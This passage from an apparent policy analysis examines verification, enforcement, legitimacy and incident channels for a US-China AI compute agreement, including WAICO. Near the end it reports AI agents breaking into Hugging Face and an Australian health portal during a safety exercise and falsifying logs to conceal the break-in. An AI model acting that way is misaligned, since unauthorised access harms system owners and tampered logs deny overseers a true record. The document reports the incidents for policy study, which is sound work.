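| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Experts must still develop and test suitable devices |
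| Sensors | Power meters help estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; the trusted computers need building |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon; depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in staff accounts | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
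| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages supply evidence | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the results |

Inspectors could use the sensors and trusted computers to account for the institute's chip time. The institute has 2.9 million chip-hours available over 60 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of them if the chips work at 40% of their theoretical speed. If inspectors could confirm harmless uses for more than three-quarters of the total, too little would remain for a prohibited run. If the chips could reach 60% of their theoretical speed, inspectors would have to account for 84%, so the share they need to confirm depends on how efficient they think Chinese engineers are.

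The draft's limit is also low for these methods, which Baker and colleagues designed for computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The Hohhot run, with two thousand chips running for two months, is at the bottom of that range, and a run that only just broke the limit would use a quarter as much computing. Methods that rely on samples and estimates may not distinguish such a small violation from a measurement error.

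Even perfect records would not settle whether the model was medical. Inspectors might confirm that the institute trained it on protein data and medical papers, but it might still be able to design a pathogen. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe dual use as a general dilemma for arms control. The exemption would be easier to apply if it set measurable conditions in advance, such as a maximum score on a test of general abilities. But Baker and colleagues regard writing technical rules that achieve their purpose as a separate unsolved problem.

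Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how soon verification tools could be ready. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Most other methods would need years of research. One exception is a secure processor fitted next to an existing chip to check its work. Engineers could probably design and test one version of it in under two years.

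Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a small group of chips. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently be combined with other groups for a large training run. This limit resembles the sensor at the missile factory because inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. It would have suited the institute's declared work for army hospitals.

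*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements and ways to verify them. According to IAPS, a research group whose staff contributed, its assumptions about technology and politics are deliberately pessimistic. Such assumptions make sense when one of the world's strongest intelligence services may be trying to deceive the inspectors.

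Better tools would let inspectors answer some questions faster and less intrusively. They would not help if China refused to install them, so the political disputes over access would remain.

### From evidence to a finding

Suppose Beijing lets inspectors in and they find records of a 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run, but several days of the records are missing. The training data are mostly biological but include a large amount of computer code. American officials think the model is general-purpose and its medical use is an excuse, while Chinese officials think it is a medical model that needs to write software.

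Baker and colleagues list responses to unclear evidence that range from requesting clarification, through closer investigation and wider access, to temporarily shutting down some or all of the suspect's computers. A shutdown would stop any training under way at the declared site, but it could be expensive and would punish China before anyone had proved a violation. China would be more likely to accept a shutdown if the agreement set a short maximum length and required compensation when the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

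It would be easier to prove that China had failed to report the run in advance, because the draft requires a report whatever the model is for. But China could veto that finding too.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) overcame a similar obstacle. For years its inspectors could report whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team did name perpetrators, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. Britain then took the issue to the OPCW's members, who have no vetoes. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds, to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia and China voted against, arguing that only the Security Council could grant such a power.

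The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Technical staff had made a finding against a state with a great-power protector, and the members had acted on it. But the penalty came four years after the attacks and did little harm to Syria's government. An AI body would have to act much faster, because a prohibited run might take 15 days.

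### The vote

Some institutions have made the penalty the default to try to stop the accused from blocking a decision. When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it arranged for UN sanctions to return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote.

Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, with nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Russia and China said their return had no legal force. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, so the effect of the sanctions depended heavily on its position.

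The procedure worked as intended, but it could not make China apply sanctions that China rejected. It would also be much harder to use against China or the United States. Neither would be likely to accept it unless it applied to both, and each would expect its allies to ignore the result.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also removed the loser's veto. Its members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But they appoint the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, which let the United States block new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed deadlines. Since 11 December 2019 the body has not had the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

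In December 2022, in cases brought by China and others, WTO panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed the next month, but the WTO's Appellate Body could not hear the appeal because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. A government that had lost its veto over an AI body's findings could similarly block the appointment of inspectors or judges. The agreement could make that tactic less useful by letting officials stay in office until members chose their successors.

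### Where enforcement has worked

These cases make international enforcement look less effective than it is, partly because failures are easier to notice than successes. A collapsed court or a vetoed panel gets more news coverage than an inspection that finds nothing, and nobody can count the violations that governments decided against because they feared detection.

In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia had finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the stockpile. Inspectors kept working in both countries after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. American and Soviet inspectors also checked the removal of missiles under the INF Treaty. Under a later treaty, START I, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

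Syria shows that rival powers can cooperate on disarmament and that inspectors can still miss hidden weapons. In September 2013 Washington and Moscow, which supported opposite sides in the Syrian civil war, agreed on a plan to remove the country's chemical weapons. International teams took about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria or destroyed them there. But the government had kept some weapons undeclared, which inspectors missed, and it used sarin again in 2017.

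Even in Iraq, enforcement partly succeeded. By 2003 the country no longer had the weapons that the UN had ordered it to give up, probably in large part because of inspections and sanctions. But these had not convinced the American government that Iraq had disarmed.

But states sign agreements they think they can keep, so the record of existing treaties may make compliance look easier than it would be for a strict limit on AI.

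### Help or punishment?

Scholars have argued over how much penalties matter. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), observed that states generally keep their treaties, and that treaty bodies seldom use sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise. They attributed most violations to unclear rules, governments' limited control over what happens on their territory, and the time needed to make changes. They proposed clarifying the rules, publishing information and helping states comply.

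In the Hohhot case, the term "medical technology" may be vague, and Beijing may not have known what the institute was doing. The technical body could rule on whether the exemption applied and help Chinese regulators improve their own checks. If confusion caused the problem, sanctions would make China less cooperative without preventing similar mistakes.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance with many treaties is high because they require little more than states would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires a large change from what states would otherwise do. States usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need larger penalties.

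By this standard, the draft is extremely deep, because its limit is hundreds of times smaller than the compute used in a 100-day training run on the Colossus supercomputer. If negotiators set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP instead, the owner of Colossus could comply without changing its plans, and its compliance would be very little evidence of whether the agreement worked.

The destruction of chemical weapons supports both arguments. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the United States signed the convention, so that part of the agreement required less change than it appears to. Russia needed help destroying its weapons, and the United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye in Siberia. Sanctions probably would not have gotten the plant built.

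For AI, the best response depends on why the violation happened. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, which is appropriate if the violation came from a misunderstanding. But those five days would do little to stop a government that had decided to overtake its rival, and at Hohhot they would use up a third of the time before the run passed the limit.

### What penalty could move the United States or China?

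A government deciding whether to cheat would consider both the likelihood and the size of the penalty. Suppose punishment requires five steps (detection, access, a clear result, a vote, and members willing to act), each with an 80% chance of success. The chance of punishment is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter cheating. If the accused has a veto and the vote has only a 10% chance of going against it, the chance of punishment falls to about 4% and the penalty must be more than 24 times the gain. These probabilities are invented and would not be independent in practice, but the example shows how much a veto can weaken even severe sanctions.

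Trade penalties have changed both countries' behaviour when the stakes were modest. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs. The European Union threatened $2.2 billion of tariffs, partly on products from politically important states, such as citrus fruit from Florida. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month. In August 2014 the Appellate Body ruled against China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan. China abolished its export quotas at the start of 2015.

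These penalties worked because each government was protecting an industry and could give way without serious harm. They would matter much less to a leader who thought a secret model would decide a war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted much of its trade, but three years later Russia had not withdrawn. China's economy is roughly nine times as large as Russia's, and America's is larger still, so comparable sanctions on either country would do far more damage to the countries imposing them.

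Force carries its own risks. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China among those against and 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its remaining nuclear material. An attack on Hohhot could have the same effect, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

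The United States and China are the countries best able to hurt each other. An AI body might therefore do better to authorise and limit retaliation between them than to organise sanctions by everyone else. The WTO has done this in disputes over American duties. In 2019 its arbitrators allowed China to retaliate against up to $3.6 billion of American trade a year, and in 2022 they allowed a further $645 million. A fixed limit gives the injured side some satisfaction and makes escalation less likely, provided both governments accept it.

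The body could also let the United States carry out one training run as large as China's. This would cancel any advantage China had gained, and Washington would need no help from other members. The penalty makes sense if the limit is meant to stop either country from getting ahead, but if the limit is meant to prevent loss of control, the penalty would create a second dangerous model.

In that case it would be better to take away the institute's chips, which the draft allows. At 2025 prices, 2,000 H100 chips cost about $60 million, a trivial sum for China. But the institute couldn't repeat the run until it replaced them, which the body's tracking of new chips would make harder. China would still have to let someone collect the chips.

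## How great-power disputes affect a body's legitimacy

If an enforcement body told its members to stop selling chips to China, or to the United States, most of them would lose money by obeying. They would be more likely to obey if they believed the body had the right to give the order, and a dispute between the two powers can weaken that belief.

In the earlier example, enforcement took five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, so the chance of punishment was about 33%. If distrust of the body halved the chance that members would act, from 80% to 40%, the chance of punishment would fall to about 16%. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be more than six times the gain, instead of three.

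### Two meanings of legitimacy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. An institution has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to rule under stated moral or legal standards. Ruling here means making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. An institution has *sociological legitimacy* if people widely believe it has the right to rule.

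Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn's *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (2019) defines legitimacy in the sociological sense, as an audience's belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately. Audiences can disagree, so an AI body might be legitimate in Brasília but not in Washington.

Effectiveness is separate from legitimacy. A body could stop secret training runs through fear of sanctions alone, even if most governments thought its rules unjust. It could also be fair and popular but unable to find a hidden data centre.

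Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's normative legitimacy partly by whether democratic states continue to consent to it. They do not think the consent of states in general is enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have had little choice but to agree. The institution must also avoid serious injustice, do about as much good as any feasible alternative, and broadly follow its own procedures and declared goals. Outsiders need enough information to challenge what it does.

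The Chinese government is very unlikely to accept a test of legitimacy that gives the consent of democracies more weight than its own. Its diplomats usually argue that sovereign states are equal, whatever their form of government. American and Chinese officials could therefore disagree about whether a body was legitimate even if they agreed on everything it had done.

### How a dispute can damage a body

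The body could lose legitimacy if its rules seem to serve one state's purpose. If negotiators set a compute threshold just above China's best models, Chinese officials would see it as the American chip controls in another form. A ban on publishing strong open-weight models would raise the same suspicion. Either rule might still be justified on safety grounds, and the body would then lose sociological legitimacy in China without deserving to.

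Publishing the evidence for each rule would help the body's legitimacy, but some of the evidence may be secret. The American government's test of AI models' cyberattack abilities is classified. If the body based a threshold on the results, every other government would have to trust the American account of them.

Applying a rule unequally can damage a body's legitimacy as much as a biased rule can. By the end of 2016, nine of the International Criminal Court's ten formal investigations concerned African countries. Several African governments accused the court of ignoring powerful states, and Burundi left in 2017. The complaint was only partly fair, since the governments of Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali had themselves asked for investigations. Burundi also had its own motive for leaving, because the court's prosecutor was examining killings there. But the critics were right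 that the strongest governments had largely escaped scrutiny, since the United States, Russia and China had never joined.

An AI body might acquire a similar record even if its staff were unbiased. If the United States and China could block rulings against themselves but Brazil could not, the body's published findings would concern only weaker countries.

Deadlock damages legitimacy differently, because members may still accept the rules but stop expecting anything from the institution. After the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the European Union, China and other members continued to support the trade rules but set up their own arrangement for appeals in 2020. Members of an AI body might find it harder to set up a substitute, since its inspectors would need access to the same American and Chinese data centres.

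Finally, one of the powers may leave. The United States, until then the largest donor to the World Health Organization, withdrew from it in January 2026. The organisation could carry on with less money because most of its work takes place in other countries. If the United States left an AI body, about three-quarters of the known computing power would be outside that body. The remaining members would have to explain to their own companies why those companies should obey limits that the leading companies did not have to obey.

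### When the two powers agree

A body could also lose its legitimacy if Washington and Beijing agree, because other governments might conclude that the two had written the rules to keep everyone else behind. The mutual veto on the US-China Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would give those governments good reason to think so.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a close precedent. In August 1967 the American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts of it to a disarmament conference in Geneva. India refused to sign the treaty, calling its privileges for five nuclear powers discriminatory, and later built its own weapons. In 2017, after decades of frustration with the nuclear powers' slow disarmament, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

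Yet almost every country did join the NPT, and most have complied with it. They accepted unequal terms partly because the treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power and made their neighbours less likely to build a bomb. A US-China agreement on AI could win similar support if it protected other countries from real dangers and gave them access to useful systems. Without such benefits, governments that had no part in writing the rules would have little reason to turn away a company that wanted to train a prohibited model on their territory.

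### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Equal voting is one way to address the fear of great-power control. China has included it in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. That November, after Trump had flown home, Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that WAICO could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

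*China Plants The Flag*, in the newsletter aicentral (2026), reports that no country publicly announced for a year that it would join WAICO. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. More followed, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam, which signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The table uses the membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

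| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Zambia, Mozambique, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
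| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

These 37 countries hold nearly half the world's population, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, put the number of founding states at 38. Most still have to complete domestic approval procedures. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to do so. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month.

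Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the fullest account of the WAICO agreement's terms, based on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. If all 38 members voted, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block one, and China would have no veto.

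The organisation covers only civilian AI, and its members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Its work consists mainly of training, joint research and matching countries that need AI applications with suppliers. It also aims to harmonise technical standards and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these functions involves inspecting a data centre or penalising a member. In 2025 Xi described a body that could set governance rules, which is more than the members have so far agreed to.

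WAICO's growth is weak evidence that its members would accept enforcement. A government that signed up for training places and weather warnings gave up very little, and it might refuse to join a body that could close the country's largest data centre.

Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council for the BRICS group, warns that equal votes in the organization do not guarantee members equal influence over how officials prepare decisions. The organization's headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty documents. The agreement calls for regional balance in choosing the council's chair and the secretariat, but does not require regions to take turns. It does not set up a permanent independent panel of scientists.

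The organisation can also accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. The agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of donations, so a large Chinese company could lawfully pay for much of the work on a technical standard that favoured its own products. By Buchanan and Keohane's standards, these missing rules matter more than the location of the headquarters, because outsiders could not easily check whether the organisation was following its declared aims.

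No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when Sytnik wrote. Seven of the 11 BRICS members signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. China could not get a joint endorsement even from BRICS, a friendly forum. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO.

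### Chinese and Western readings

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to countries that the AI boom has left behind. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) contrasts international cooperation with a "solo performance by a single country", presumably the United States. WAICO's founding agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the organisation says it will help the UN carry out its existing plans for AI.

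António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. His presence gave WAICO some of the UN's standing, even though it is independent of the UN system. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO does not yet meet that principle, because the United States, India, Japan and the European Union are not members.

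Many Western analysts see WAICO as a Chinese bid for influence. Tanner and colleagues describe an ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that analysts interviewed by Reuters thought China wanted to make the rules for AI as well as supply it. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape standards together or adopt Chinese ones.

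Both readings can be true. China can expand its influence by giving poorer countries something they want, as the United States has often done with aid. The academic study *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares 15 AI governance bodies and agreements and concludes that the field is gaining a "second center of gravity". According to aicentral's report on the study, none of the eight Western or like-minded institutions in the comparison put development at the centre of its agenda, so WAICO's founders had found a real gap.

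Xiong (2026) goes further in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, a sympathetic account that contrasts WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD whose core members are rich democracies. He argues that rich countries offer other countries finished products to use, whereas WAICO would help those countries build their own skills and infrastructure. This fairly describes WAICO's stated aims, but the organisation has not yet had time to build anything. Xiong also calls all the founders members of the Global South, a label that fits Russia and Serbia poorly, and China is one of the two leading AI powers.

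### The American refusal

Washington has made no comparable offer to share control of AI rules. In his Shenzhen speech on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He objected to international control of AI but did not deny that AI could be dangerous.

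That week he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, CNA reported. He may therefore accept a deal with China but reject a body in which other countries have a vote. Such a deal would be easier to reach than a worldwide treaty, but other countries would see it as similar to the 1967 arrangement.

The refusal also weakens any claim that a future body would be neutral. If the body began work without the United States, Trump or a like-minded successor could call every finding against an American company foreign interference. If the United States joined on the condition that no one could rule against it, other members would have their own reason to reject the body's findings.

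### How states create competing institutions

*Contested Multilateralism* (Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, 2014) describes how governments use one international institution to challenge another. If a coalition is dissatisfied with the rules or mission of an existing body and cannot change it from inside, its members can move the issue to another organisation with rules that suit them better, which Morse and Keohane call *regime shifting*, or found a new one, which they call *competitive regime creation*. Either way, the coalition needs an alternative good enough to make its threat to go elsewhere believable.

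Germany and other supporters of wind and solar power thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to these sources, so in 2009 they helped to found the International Renewable Energy Agency. The older agency survived, and the work of the two now overlaps.

WAICO only partly fits this account. Beijing is dissatisfied with Western-led AI groups and has founded an organisation with a different mission. But no enforcement body exists for it to undermine, and WAICO's declared aims do not require members to break any existing rule. A country can send officials to Shanghai for training and still follow the OECD's AI principles.

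American officials may press countries in this overlap to choose a side. The State Department has drafted a letter telling countries that membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives that conflict with it. The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* reports that the draft is addressed to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI and does not name China. It is unclear whether Washington will send the letter. If it does, governments that want American chips would have a strong reason to avoid WAICO, whatever they think of its aims.

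Competing institutions would change the bargaining inside an enforcement body because China and the United States could each use an alternative to win concessions without leaving. If a majority voted for a rule that China disliked, China could threaten to take the issue to WAICO, which already has a founding treaty and dozens of members. The United States could make a similar threat with its own coalition.

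Conflicting safety findings would damage the enforcement body's legitimacy even more. Suppose it declared a Chinese model unsafe to release, and WAICO then approved the model under a different standard. A health ministry in Zambia would have to decide which finding to believe, probably without the experts to test the model itself. It might reasonably choose the Chinese model if that were cheaper, and the ban would then have much less effect.

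Competition can also do some good. If WAICO trains engineers and shares useful applications, the enforcement body will be under pressure to offer comparable benefits. Poorer countries would gain bargaining power from having two organisations competing for their support.

### What other governments want

In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building ahead of safety, unlike most of the other groups. Capacity-building means acquiring the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. A ministry that cannot afford chips may care more about obtaining AI than about limiting the most powerful models abroad. But the ranking does not mean that governments oppose safety rules, because it does not show how much less they valued safety.

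Members' reasons for joining WAICO fit this ranking. Uzbekistan expects to attract expertise and technology, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of speeches in Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke more generally of its commitment to digital transformation.

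Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. According to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Its critical minerals give it something to trade, which many poorer countries lack.

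Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, argues that most developing countries want this freedom to deal with both sides. In his description, the American approach starts from security and limits access to trusted partners, while the Chinese approach starts from development and allows wider participation. This contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified, because the United States also promotes AI exports for growth, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

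India wants to speak for developing countries itself, which gives it a reason to keep its distance from the Chinese-led WAICO. Sytnik thinks India might join if the organisation gave members real influence over decisions. She also recommends that Moscow treat WAICO as one channel among several and keep talking to other leading AI countries, which suggests that even Russia may not fully trust it.

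Rich countries do not always follow Washington. At the Global Dialogue, the EU's representative called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Asia-Pacific meeting that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. Trump rejected global regulation in the same city the next day.

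An enforcement body that offered only prohibitions would disappoint most of the governments whose support it needed. It could win more of them over by pairing limits on the most dangerous systems with guaranteed access to safer ones. Under this arrangement, the United States and China would lose money and some control over their exports. It might also satisfy governments but not the scientists, companies and campaigners who put safety first.

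### Public opinion

Audiences also learn about distant institutions mainly from governments. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested how much government statements matter. They ran a survey experiment on five international organisations with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants saw praise or criticism of an organisation from different sources, then reported how much confidence they had in it.

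Statements from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than statements from the organisations themselves. Criticism had more effect than praise, and it had an effect whether it concerned an organisation's procedures or its results.

If this held for AI, a president who called inspectors spies would damage the body's legitimacy in a way its press office could not easily repair. Fair procedures would not fully protect the body, since people can believe an accusation without checking it. The effect might be larger for a new body, because most people would have no earlier opinion of it.

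The experiment measured the effect of brief messages alone, but a real dispute would last for months. People would hear defenders as well as critics, and Americans who dislike their president might trust a body more after he attacked it. The experiment also had no Chinese participants. The Chinese government has far more control over what people hear, so its criticism might meet little public disagreement.

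Surveys show considerable support for AI rules in principle. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China. About three-quarters expected international laws to play a part in regulating AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until developers had proved it safe, or never built.

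These answers don't show support for an enforcement body, because "international laws" could mean a shared standard for labelling AI images or a treaty that lets foreign officials shut down a data centre. American and Chinese respondents might favour such a treaty until inspectors arrived in their own country. A better test would describe a specific body to people in both countries, tell some of them that it had just ruled against their own government, and compare their answers with everyone else's. Even that would measure only reactions to a description, because nobody has yet seen such a body make a decision.

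## Agreements that do not require shared aims

The United States and China could agree to warn each other about a runaway AI system even though the United States wants to dominate the industry and China wants AI in every factory. Warnings would require little of either country, and neither would have to say what it wants AI for. Other limited agreements would require more, such as similar national laws, or inspections in return for chips. Each would avoid some of the disputes that an enforcement body would face.

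### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart formal talks on AI risks, which had lapsed after the Geneva meeting two years earlier. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue without detailing its scope. Bessent spoke more specifically of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

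The talks began about four months later, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. Their seniority helps, but neither runs a technical agency, and a tariff dispute could interrupt talks that depend on the trade mechanism.

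At the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

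| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, scope unstated |
| Washington, September | A dialogue to meet by November and an incident channel | A dialogue on risks and benefits, next round in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Shared interest in undefined "minimum guardrails" | Closer communication to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

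The promised round of the dialogue was separate from the Shenzhen summit. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the round for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, and were still working out the agenda and participants. In a Caixin commentary of 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or produced anything.

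The governments have agreed to have an incident channel, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### What the channel would have to report

VOA describes two incidents in its account of what the channel might handle. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to conceal what they had done. The second break-in was in Australia, which later reported that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government portal for health data.

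Experts suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If both victims had been in China, Triolo's threshold would have covered both break-ins, but Chan's might not have covered either.

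A low threshold for reporting would produce more alerts, many of them trivial, and each would expose a weakness in somebody's model. A high threshold would exclude the near misses from which the two governments could learn most. The governments could use the channel for urgent calls about serious harm and a monthly exchange about everything else.

Timing would also be a problem. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July. Had the target been a Chinese platform, Beijing could have spent a week investigating an apparent American cyberattack before anyone in Washington could explain it. Triolo argues that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, but even a strict duty to report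 would not help until the company noticed the incident.

Beijing might not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that a break-in was deliberate. A denial alone would not change their estimate. But suppose American officials could produce convincing technical records after 80% of real accidents and could fake them after only 20% of deliberate attacks. Receiving the records would then lower the Chinese estimate to 20%, and not receiving them would raise it to 80%. An honest government could therefore look guilty if the agents had tampered with the logs, as happened at Hugging Face.

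### The maritime model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, has proposed a permanent version of the dialogue. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two sides agree on definitions of risks and incidents, routinely share information, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists.

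Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. They conclude from such precedents that talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. The officers can discuss how close two ships should sail without agreeing about who owns the South China Sea.

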